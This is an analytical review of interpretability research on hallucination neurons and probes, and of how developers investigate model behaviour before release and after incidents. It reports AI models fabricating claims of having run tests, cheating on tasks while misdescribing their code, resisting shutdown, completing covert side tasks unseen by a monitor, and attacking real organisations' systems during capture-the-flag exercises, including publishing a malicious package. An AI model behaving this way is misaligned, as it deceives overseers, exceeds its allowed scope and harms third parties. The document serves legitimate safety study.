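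The team also investigated when the neurons form. They applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model. The classifiers did better than guessing in all six models, with an AUROC above 86% on TriviaQA in both Mistral models. The team then ranked all neurons by how little their weights had changed in fine-tuning, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97. The Gemma and Llama averages were above 0.58, compared with an expected 0.5 for random neurons. So the signal seems to exist before fine-tuning, as Ferrando and colleagues found for their features in Gemma. But the experiment tested only whether the neurons predict hallucination, so it doesn't establish that they cause hallucination in a base model.

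### Repeating the detection result

Nine months later, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and on MedGemma 4B, its medical variant. Each run found between 2 and 10 H-Neurons, which again predicted false answers. In Gemma, the AUROC was 81% on TriviaQA, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

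Cavus and colleagues report that their results exceed the original ones, but the two papers measure different things. Their gaps of 31, 47 and 13 points are AUROC scores minus 50%, the score for guessing. The original gaps of 15, 15 and 11 points are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. The classifier with an AUROC of 81% had an accuracy of only 71%, and random neurons do better than guessing, so the bigger gaps don't show better detection.

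A fairer comparison uses classifiers trained on TriviaQA and averages their accuracy over true and false answers. For Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues got 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on biomedical questions and 65% on search questions, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% in the original study. That is a reasonable replication, though a difference in labelling may have affected it. The new study counted refusals as wrong answers, so a question that the model declined ten times would count as a hallucination, whereas the original study left such questions out.

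The neurons predict hallucinations much less well on other kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on five models in six areas, including trivia, law, finance and code. The average AUROC was 78% in the area used for training and 56% in the others. Some classifiers scored far below chance in a new area. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 21% on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones.

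Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons. Their tasks don't quite support that, since several ask the model to choose a label. A model that misjudges the tone of a financial news item or misses a security flaw has made a mistake, but it hasn't invented a fact. Vaddi and Vaddi also left out the division by the layer's output when they calculated CETT. Together, the two replications show that the neurons can predict errors across several sets of short factual questions, but a company couldn't assume they would work for anything else.

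### Checking for interchangeable neurons

A localisation claim is a claim that a behaviour depends on particular identified units rather than on many interchangeable ones. Good predictions don't establish this, because under an L1 penalty the selection between neurons that carry the same information is almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same CETT, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 between them. The penalty is 2λ whether one neuron has all the weight or each has a weight of 1, so which neuron is selected depends on small accidents in the data. An L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

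Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim of this kind. One looks for substitutes by comparing each H-Neuron with all the neurons that were not selected. Across the three question sets in Gemma, 19 of 22 H-Neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one unselected neuron. Some of this correlation may come from the measure itself, since CETT divides the value of every neuron in a layer by the same number.

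Another check repeated the selection on five random resamples of the data and compared the resulting lists of neurons. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions, so changing the classifier's examples replaced a good part of the list.

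A third check swaps the L1 penalty for an L2 penalty and looks at the neurons with the largest weights. For TriviaQA, only one of the ten H-Neurons was among the top ten under L2. The overlap was two of eight for biomedical questions and none of four for search questions.

The team also compared the lists for different questions and models. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, which would almost never happen by chance when choosing from 348,160. No neuron was on all three lists. One neuron in layer 16 was on both the trivia and biomedical lists for Gemma, and on the biomedical list for MedGemma. It would be a natural candidate for testing alone, but Cavus and colleagues did not do this. (Their remaining check, on switching the neurons off, concerns influence more than location.)

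The thresholds for passing these checks are rules of thumb, as the team admits, but the results agree with one another. The procedure finds a few representatives of larger groups of neurons, and nobody has shown that those representatives matter more than their neighbours. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing this directly by switching off the closest substitutes and comparing the effect, but they haven't done it.

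### Random neurons and ordinary probes

If the signal is widespread, a large enough random sample of neurons should also contain it. In July 2026, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested this on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They trained probes on the neurons of three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B. The best probes had AUROCs of 77% to 86%. Probes using 500 random neurons from the same layer scored less than one point lower in every model. Choosing the neurons carefully mattered mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50.

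The medical signal may be harder to read than these scores suggest, because the researchers pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% of the questions in one set and 5% in another. Going by the published counts, a predictor that knew only which set a question came from would have an AUROC of about 77% for Meditron, compared with the probe's 80%, and about 76% for PMC-LLaMA, compared with the probe's 77%. Within the two sets of exam questions, the probes for these models scored only 58% to 61%. The evidence for Llama is stronger, because the probe reached 86% and knowing the set would give about 67%.

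Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, avoided this problem by testing each set of general-knowledge questions separately. They read the neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Using one collection of facts, they ranked neurons by how much their average contribution differed between questions answered truthfully and questions answered falsely. They then trained probes on the chosen neurons for two other collections.

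They compared these with ordinary probes, which use the whole model's running vector at the final layer. Both kinds received the same number of inputs, several thousand. On TriviaQA, simple probes on the selected neurons had AUROCs of 74% to 80% in three models, compared with 72% to 76% for ordinary ones. When the team used a small neural network as the probe, the scores rose to between 82% and 84% and the difference nearly disappeared. Part of the advantage came from the choice of layer, since ordinary probes sometimes did slightly better on an earlier layer.

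Random neurons slightly outperformed the selected ones in all three models on the dataset used for selection. Selection helped most with very small sets. On TriviaQA, a simple probe using sixteen selected neurons beat the ordinary final-layer probe. Derogar Odolou and colleagues describe the selected neurons as an efficient summary of the signal, not as its only source. They ranked neurons differently from the Tsinghua team, so this isn't a direct test of H-Neurons. But it makes the small size of the original set less surprising, because a handful of neurons can summarise much of the information when thousands carry overlapping parts of it.

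### Whether switching neurons off reduces errors

A neuron could be replaceable as a predictor and still influence the answers. In their remaining check, Cavus and colleagues switched off nine H-Neurons in Gemma, which lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the difference between the two was one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. They call this a causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their reported significance test (p < 0.001) compares switching off the H-Neurons with leaving the model unchanged. They report no test against the random neurons.

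Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's accuracy. If these neurons push a model towards false answers, accuracy should have risen, or at least not fallen. Perhaps Gemma started declining questions it used to get right, which the accuracy score can't show because a refusal counts as an error. Doubling the neurons' activity lowered accuracy too, to 49.0%. In MedGemma, which was tested on biomedical questions, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the neurons off and to 46.7% with their activity doubled. Small losses from both changes look more like general disruption than control over hallucination, but the team did not test whether other abilities suffered.

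These runs involved fewer neurons than the original, which selected roughly 35 in Gemma 3 4B, so their effect should be smaller. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 new questions in each area, and found almost no effect. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1 points in the area where they had been found.

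Vankadaru and colleagues tried three ways of steering, all at the layer where detection worked best. Changing the selected neurons produced a swing of 0.012 in the model's output, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the uncertainty around the difference included zero. None of their 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant after correction for the number of tests. Some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect, but the larger ones showed no advantage either. The team limits this conclusion to steering at one layer.

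Directions found by probes have the same weakness as individual neurons. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along such directions corrected 0% of hallucinations in models of different designs and sizes. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, one direction identified invented names. Rotating it 15 degrees towards a direction for refusal raised one measure of refusals from 13% to 60% on a harder test. Good control may therefore need a different direction from good detection, even if the two can be combined.

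The best evidence on the other side concerns false references. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B for references to academic papers and checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each. They used CETT, but addressed some of the problems of L1 by adding a small L2 penalty and repeating the selection on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of these runs, which left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference, out of almost 1.8 million.

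Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Doing the same for the other parts made little difference to the accuracy of identifiers, slightly reduced the accuracy of years, and lowered the accuracy of venues from 41.2% to 35.1%. Switching off random neurons gave worse results than switching off the selected ones on four of the five parts, and about the same on the fifth (p = 0.062).

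Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven of them. The control result is also puzzling, because switching off random neurons, at most a few hundred, cut the accuracy of titles to 59.9%, whereas random neurons had practically no effect in the experiments by Vaddi and Vaddi. Either long lists of references are unusually easy to disrupt or the figures are noisy, and a larger sample would help to decide which. Still, this experiment measured the errors themselves and found that some went away, which the studies of H-Neurons have not done. It also suggests that there is no general hallucination signal even within one reference, because a probe trained on one part performed close to chance on the others.

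Neurons chosen by CETT can therefore influence what a model says, at least when researchers change them strongly. There is little evidence that H-Neurons in particular cause ordinary factual errors. The evidence that they affect compliance still comes from the original experiments, since none of these later studies repeated the four tests.

### A common cause with sycophancy

The over-compliance theory needs more evidence than an effect on all four tests, because a group of 35 neurons is likely to have mixed functions. Some could affect whether the model invents facts, and others whether it flatters the user. Scaling the whole group would then change both behaviours even if the two had separate causes.

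*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) suggests that sycophancy itself has several parts. It compared the internal directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user. The two agreement directions were similar in early layers and diverged from around layer 10, while the praise direction was largely separate throughout. Any explanation based on one general wish to please would have to account for these differences.

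*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) addresses the link with hallucination more directly. It uses separate interventions against hallucination and sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, involving largely different attention heads and directions, and tests whether turning on one affects the behaviour targeted by the other. The paper concludes that the mechanisms are separate, but its method depends on that separation. Two interventions can also work separately on behaviours that share a cause earlier in the computation.

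To show that hallucination and sycophancy share a cause, researchers would have to find that the same individual neurons are more active than usual both when a model invents a fact and when it gives in to a mistaken user. They would also have to show that returning those neurons to their normal levels reduces both faults, and that doing the same with random neurons doesn't. The Tsinghua experiments identified the neurons using trivia questions and then artificially changed their activity during the compliance tests, so they don't show whether the neurons contribute to sycophancy without that intervention. For now, over-compliance is a reasonable hypothesis about H-Neurons, but less evidence supports it than supports their ability to predict wrong answers to factual questions.

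## How internal analysis is used before a model is released

The Tsinghua team knew which kind of error they wanted to explain. A developer about to release a model usually doesn't. It has thousands of transcripts and has to work out which of them, if any, hide a problem. Anthropic describes how it uses internal analysis at this stage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. (The two share the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted customers.)

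### From flagged transcripts to patterns

Anthropic's monitoring first flags transcripts in which the model's behaviour looks concerning. A Claude model then investigates each transcript using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation at a given token in words. Claude looks for places where the activations seem to represent something the model didn't write or show in its behaviour. It groups the findings into patterns, and people review the groups. Each pattern also gets a score on a five-point scale for how much the decoded activations reveal about the model's motives, regardless of its outward behaviour.

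In one of the ten patterns Anthropic lists, the model left out a caveat it seemed to represent as important. In another, it wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the explanations suggested it had already decided to take it. It also took consequential steps that nobody had requested while representing the user as having approved them, and it broke rules that it represented as rules while describing its actions as routine.

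Anthropic considers none of these patterns a sign of a significant misalignment problem and says they match what it saw in earlier models. That match is weak reassurance, because the earlier models may have had the same faults. Anthropic also doesn't report how many transcripts the investigator read, how often each pattern appeared or how many findings the human reviewers rejected, so readers can't tell which patterns are common and which are rare.

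### A simulation that never ran

In one coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two versions of its strategy. It had no tool for running code, but it wrote in the testing notes at the end of its reply that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". At those tokens, the NLA explanations described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic calls this pattern fabrication awareness.

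The model couldn't run code, so it was clear without an NLA that its claim to have run a simulation was false. The NLA helps determine whether the model had lost track of what it had done or was representing the runs as made up, which affects how to fix the problem. If the model lost track, it may need a clearer record of its actions. If it represented the runs as made up and reported them anyway, it may have learned in training that graders like to see test results.

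The explanations support the second account but don't prove it, because the activations probably also encode the fact that the chat had no tools. The NLA's verbalizer may have inferred from that fact alone that any test results were invented.

A useful comparison would be a session in which a rigged tool returns false results that the model has no reason to doubt. The model's report would again be false, but the model could not know that. If the explanations still mentioned invention, they would not be detecting awareness. A developer could also edit the explanations and steer the model with the difference to see whether it stops claiming tests it never ran. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model this way by changing "reward" to "penalty". Anthropic reports no experiment of this kind on Mythos 5.1, so its ten patterns show what the NLA reads in the activations, not what caused the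 behaviour.

In Anthropic's other worked example, the model behaved well. Over many simulated months it talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it, declined to make the user's big decisions and kept suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but several explanations described it as a graded exercise, including one that called it a "reward-model scoring example". A test of the model's behavior alone would have recorded a pass. The explanations make it unclear whether the model would do as well with a user it took to be real.

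### What the procedure can miss

The investigator mostly reads transcripts that monitoring has already flagged because the model's outward behaviour looked wrong. It will therefore seldom see faults that leave an answer looking ordinary, as invented facts usually do. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would show how much the monitoring misses and how often the NLA reports something worrying when nothing is wrong.

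All the activations also came from an early snapshot of the model. Training continued afterwards, so the released model may fabricate test results more or less often than the snapshot did. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which two investigator models each put every Claude model through the same set of about 2,100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task, or to misrepresent files or earlier messages. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model still represents its remaining false claims as invented.

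The third weakness is that Claude is investigating Claude. Anthropic measured one form of bias by asking models to grade bad transcripts attributed either to another Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10, which is too little to matter much. Shared blind spots are a bigger concern. If Claude models tend to find the same bad argument convincing, the investigator may miss it in both the transcript and the explanation. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same material would be a partial check.

 

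### Factual errors get an outside test

Anthropic handles ordinary hallucination separately. It gave Mythos 5.1 the public questions from AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics in which the model can't search the web. A grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the result is

net score = share correct − share incorrect

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. That was slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model.

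Models that behave very differently can get the same net score. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 78.5% of questions right and 21.5% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 65% right, 8% wrong and abstains on the rest. Anthropic therefore also publishes the breakdown, which shows that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score barely changed because the two increases were about equal. If the two models did equally well on the questions they both answered, about half of Mythos 5.1's extra answers were right.

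The test can't show why the model abstains less. Training may have made it more willing to guess in general, or just recognizing a name may now more easily stop it from declining to answer, as in the Karpathy example. Anthropic could find the checkpoint at which abstentions fell and compare the activations just before and after it. If features like Haiku's can't-answer features had weakened, restoring them should bring back abstentions on the questions the model now gets wrong. If abstentions rose equally on questions it gets right, restoring the features would only have made the model more cautious.

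The NLA investigator could also read a mix of right and wrong answers without being told which were which. If the explanations mentioned guessing more often for the wrong answers, the awareness seen in the browser-game session might extend to invented facts. An ordinary model given only the questions should do the same task for comparison. The method would probably still miss many associated hallucinations, which resemble correct recall inside the model.

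Internal analysis would not replace the outside test, AA-Omniscience, which gives Anthropic a score it can compare across models. The analysis would be most useful after that score had changed unexpectedly.

### From case studies to scores

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported fewer findings but examined some of them further, including the language switching and the rigged code tool. It also describes "answer thrashing". During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer to a math problem, wrote down another, noticed the mistake and then repeated it, in increasingly agitated language. In the published example, the model kept calculating 24 and writing 48. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the answer, so training had rewarded the model for giving it.

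Anthropic's researchers found that an SAE feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during these episodes. It was also active in some other long stretches of reasoning without distressed language, so it wasn't responding only to agitated words. But the training record, not the feature, explains why the model wrote 48. To show that the state represented by the feature contributed to the loop, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether the model settled on an answer sooner.

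Anthropic relied more heavily on SAEs for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a public summary of the model's card, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model and used gradients to estimate which features mattered for an output. The features had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same collection, describes how Anthropic used such features to monitor transcripts from the later stages of training.

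Anthropic was using the NLA investigator by July, when it released Claude Opus 5. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it turned the investigator's findings into scores. cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a given internal state. A score of 1 means the state is absent, and a score of 6 or more means the explanations connect it to a concrete choice the audited model made.

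43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. September's list of patterns didn't allow such comparisons, but scoring every transcript the same way does. However, the judge relies on reading explanations to decide whether awareness affected a choice, and nobody has changed the awareness to see whether the choice changes. As cheema objects, the percentages also don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

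*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test that used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single added line in one environment. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one. Still, the test measures the direction and size of an effect without access to activations.

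In some of the detected cheating, Fable 5.2 described its code as using slightly different numbers from the ones it contained. The same author at first took these cases for grading errors because the model's descriptions sounded honest. As with the simulation that never ran, comparing the model's claim with the record was enough to expose the false description.

### Google DeepMind's case for starting simple

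Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that investigators should generally try the simplest method first. Part of their evidence comes from their own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in March 2025, tested whether sparse autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples.

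An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

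The researchers in this experiment already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, which gave the probe an advantage that investigators don't always have. Investigators can use an SAE to find things they hadn't thought to look for, as happened with the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Google DeepMind evidently still sees some use for SAEs, since it released the Gemma Scope 2 collection later the same year.

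Its second example needed no internal analysis. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had found that some models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematical problems, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting. The same wording also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

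An investigator who had started with the activations might well have found a feature that sounded like self-preservation and built a theory on it. Changing a few sentences of the prompt was quicker and tested the explanation directly. Unclear instructions may not explain every such case, though. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Palisade's researchers reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. They also found that the wording and position of the instruction made a large difference, so prompt changes can reveal what a behaviour depends on without fully explaining it.

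In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues turned these lessons into a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend choosing a concrete problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using a complicated method only where simpler ones fail. For fabricated test results, the task might be to identify sessions in which a model never ran the tests it reports. To be worth using, an NLA would have to outperform a model that only reads the transcript, which it probably couldn't do in a session without tools.

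The policy doesn't exclude internal methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár et al., January 2026) describes probes designed to detect misuse of Google's deployed models. The team tested probes under realistic conditions, found that those developed on short texts often failed on long ones, and created new designs to address this. Combining a probe that takes little compute with a language model used as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the compute used. Probes of this kind detect a problem but don't explain it.

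### The case for fuller understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. Gao compares outside experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, including things the programmer would never have thought to print. Gao expects this fuller view to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model may be deliberately hiding its aims. Knowledge of how networks compute may also carry over to future models better than tests designed for today's.

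Gao's argument depends on tools that don't yet exist for large models. As one approach, OpenAI researchers train small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, leaving so few connections that they can trace a complete circuit. Training these models takes much more computing than training ordinary models of the same ability, so for now the method can't explain why a commercial chatbot hallucinates.

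According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent Claude models on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Anthropic found the reason by reading the model's written reasoning, the simplest method available. The model recognised that a claim was false, such as the claim that the moon landing was fake, but followed its instructions because it judged the lie to be harmless.

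But the same model is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When Anthropic asked models to avoid a certain word while thinking, for example, Mythos 5.1 did better than any earlier Claude except Mythos Preview. In another test, Anthropic told it to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. It succeeded in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning turned off and 13% with it turned on. The model can therefore act covertly while writing very little for an investigator to read. But Anthropic instructed it to do so, using prompts optimised for stealth, so the test doesn't show that the model hides things on its own.

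Developers should probably start by reading the transcript and changing the prompt, then use the model's activations if two plausible explanations remain. They should also keep working on internal methods before they need them, because written reasoning may become less reliable with little warning. Anthropic doesn't always use internal methods, even where they would help most. It had a model read 800 transcripts to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. This turned up no significant signs, but a model that sandbagged well would leave few signs in a transcript.

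### What the companies disclose

In the evidence reviewed here, Anthropic publishes far more than its competitors about internal analysis at release. OpenAI has published detailed research, including a method for finding the features behind a bad answer, but those papers don't describe a routine step before release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from May 2025, lists OpenAI's checks on updates to ChatGPT, including automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests and small trials with users. None of the listed checks involved activations. The list is more than a year old, and OpenAI may do more now.

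Google DeepMind has explained how its probes detect misuse and has given outsiders tools for studying its open Gemma models. Neither the explanation nor the tools show what its staff look for inside a new Gemini model before release. Outsiders studying a closed model depend on the developer's account. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but did not assess the models.

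Even Anthropic discloses little about what it changes in response to its internal findings. The September card doesn't connect any of the ten patterns to a change in training or a delay in release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, makes a related complaint about the company's risk thresholds, arguing that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by intuition.

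In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching transcripts.

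## Investigating a model after a serious incident

Those incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by asking a model to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional company's network. According to their prompts, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in exercises built by an outside partner gave them access, and in seven runs they attacked the systems of real organisations. In the case that concerns Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

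The logs recorded what the models had done, but not why. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If that was an honest and reasonable mistake, the main remedy is to seal the test environment. If the model had good reason to think it was not in a simulation and carried on anyway, part of the fault lies in its training, and similar behaviour could appear in other work.

Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It wrote that Claude "believed" the systems it found were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company changed its mind. It now thought that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards concluding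 that it was in a simulation, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

### Reading the reasoning

The investigators relied mainly on reading what the model wrote before each of its 1,881 actions. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, though they were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security scanners later installed its package, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

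To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real 27% of the time.

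The bias is smaller than the difference between 79% and 1% suggests. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model did not have to address it. The statement in the original prompt that there was no internet access was also some reason to suspect a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the odds are still about 50 to 1 in favour of a simulation, so calling that output simulated is reasonable. After seven independent outputs, they are 128 to 99 in favour of a real system. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven outputs. They were not independent, since one very elaborate simulation could explain them all, but it would have had to imitate a large part of the internet.

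An unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents allows a fairer comparison because it stopped to investigate. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and took a position on 93% of the evidence. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while separate instances labelled 66% of it as real. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this stretch, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so its original conclusion was not a fluke.

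A model's written reasoning doesn't include everything that influences the model, and a bad argument in it can persuade the reader. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude Opus 4.8 model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% when investigators removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results. The July account had made much the same mistake as the monitor. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's case, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

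### Asking questions partway through

The second method is to cut the transcript at a chosen action, insert a message from a human, and sample the model's reply. Repeating this at many points shows how the replies change over the run.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of replies. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly took a step that might do harm, and the decline as a sign that the model's earlier choices affected how it interpreted the evidence.

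The acknowledgement rate also changed when the model had apparently learned nothing new. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the software occasionally replaces the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the rate rose from near zero to about 40%. The answers evidently depended on the context's wording as well as on what had happened.

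When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It reversed its answer in 56% of these cases, declaring the environment certainly simulated, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief to report.

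Two further comparisons showed small effects. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions. When the question described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. But promising privacy also implies that there is something to confess, which could cause the same rise.

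The main weakness of questioning a model is that its answers depend on how the questions are worded. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said in 75% of replies that it was authorised to access the system. The investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. Every time, the model conceded that it had no authorisation for such a system, but the wording of the second question strongly suggested that answer. Similarly, when a question described the research model's bias to it, the model at least partly admitted the bias in every reply. A model that tends to agree with its user might have admitted bias even if its reasoning had been sound.

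### Rerunning the transcript with changes

Resampling can test a suspected cause without asking the model about itself. Investigators return to a point in the transcript, edit what the model has seen, let it continue many times and count how often it takes the harmful action. When a rerun lasts several turns, another Claude model simulates the tool outputs. For example, if Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the targets were simulated, adding evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

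Anthropic tried this at action 67, just before the model committed to its plan. When investigators added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the edit. Adding signs of a simulation didn't clearly change that rate either. At an earlier point, action 58, the rate stayed between 74% and 89% whatever the investigators added. The model's statements about the simulation therefore can't have been the main factor in whether it went ahead.

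When one line in the latest output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because the model mostly stopped when it could no longer doubt that the target was real. However, the model wrongly treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

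The investigators also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

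Resampling also undermined the most hopeful finding in the July account. The research model had stopped on its own after recognising the name of a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the investigators reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If the outcomes were closely correlated from one set of ten actions to the next, it might never stop. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero, so the evidence of a real company did matter.

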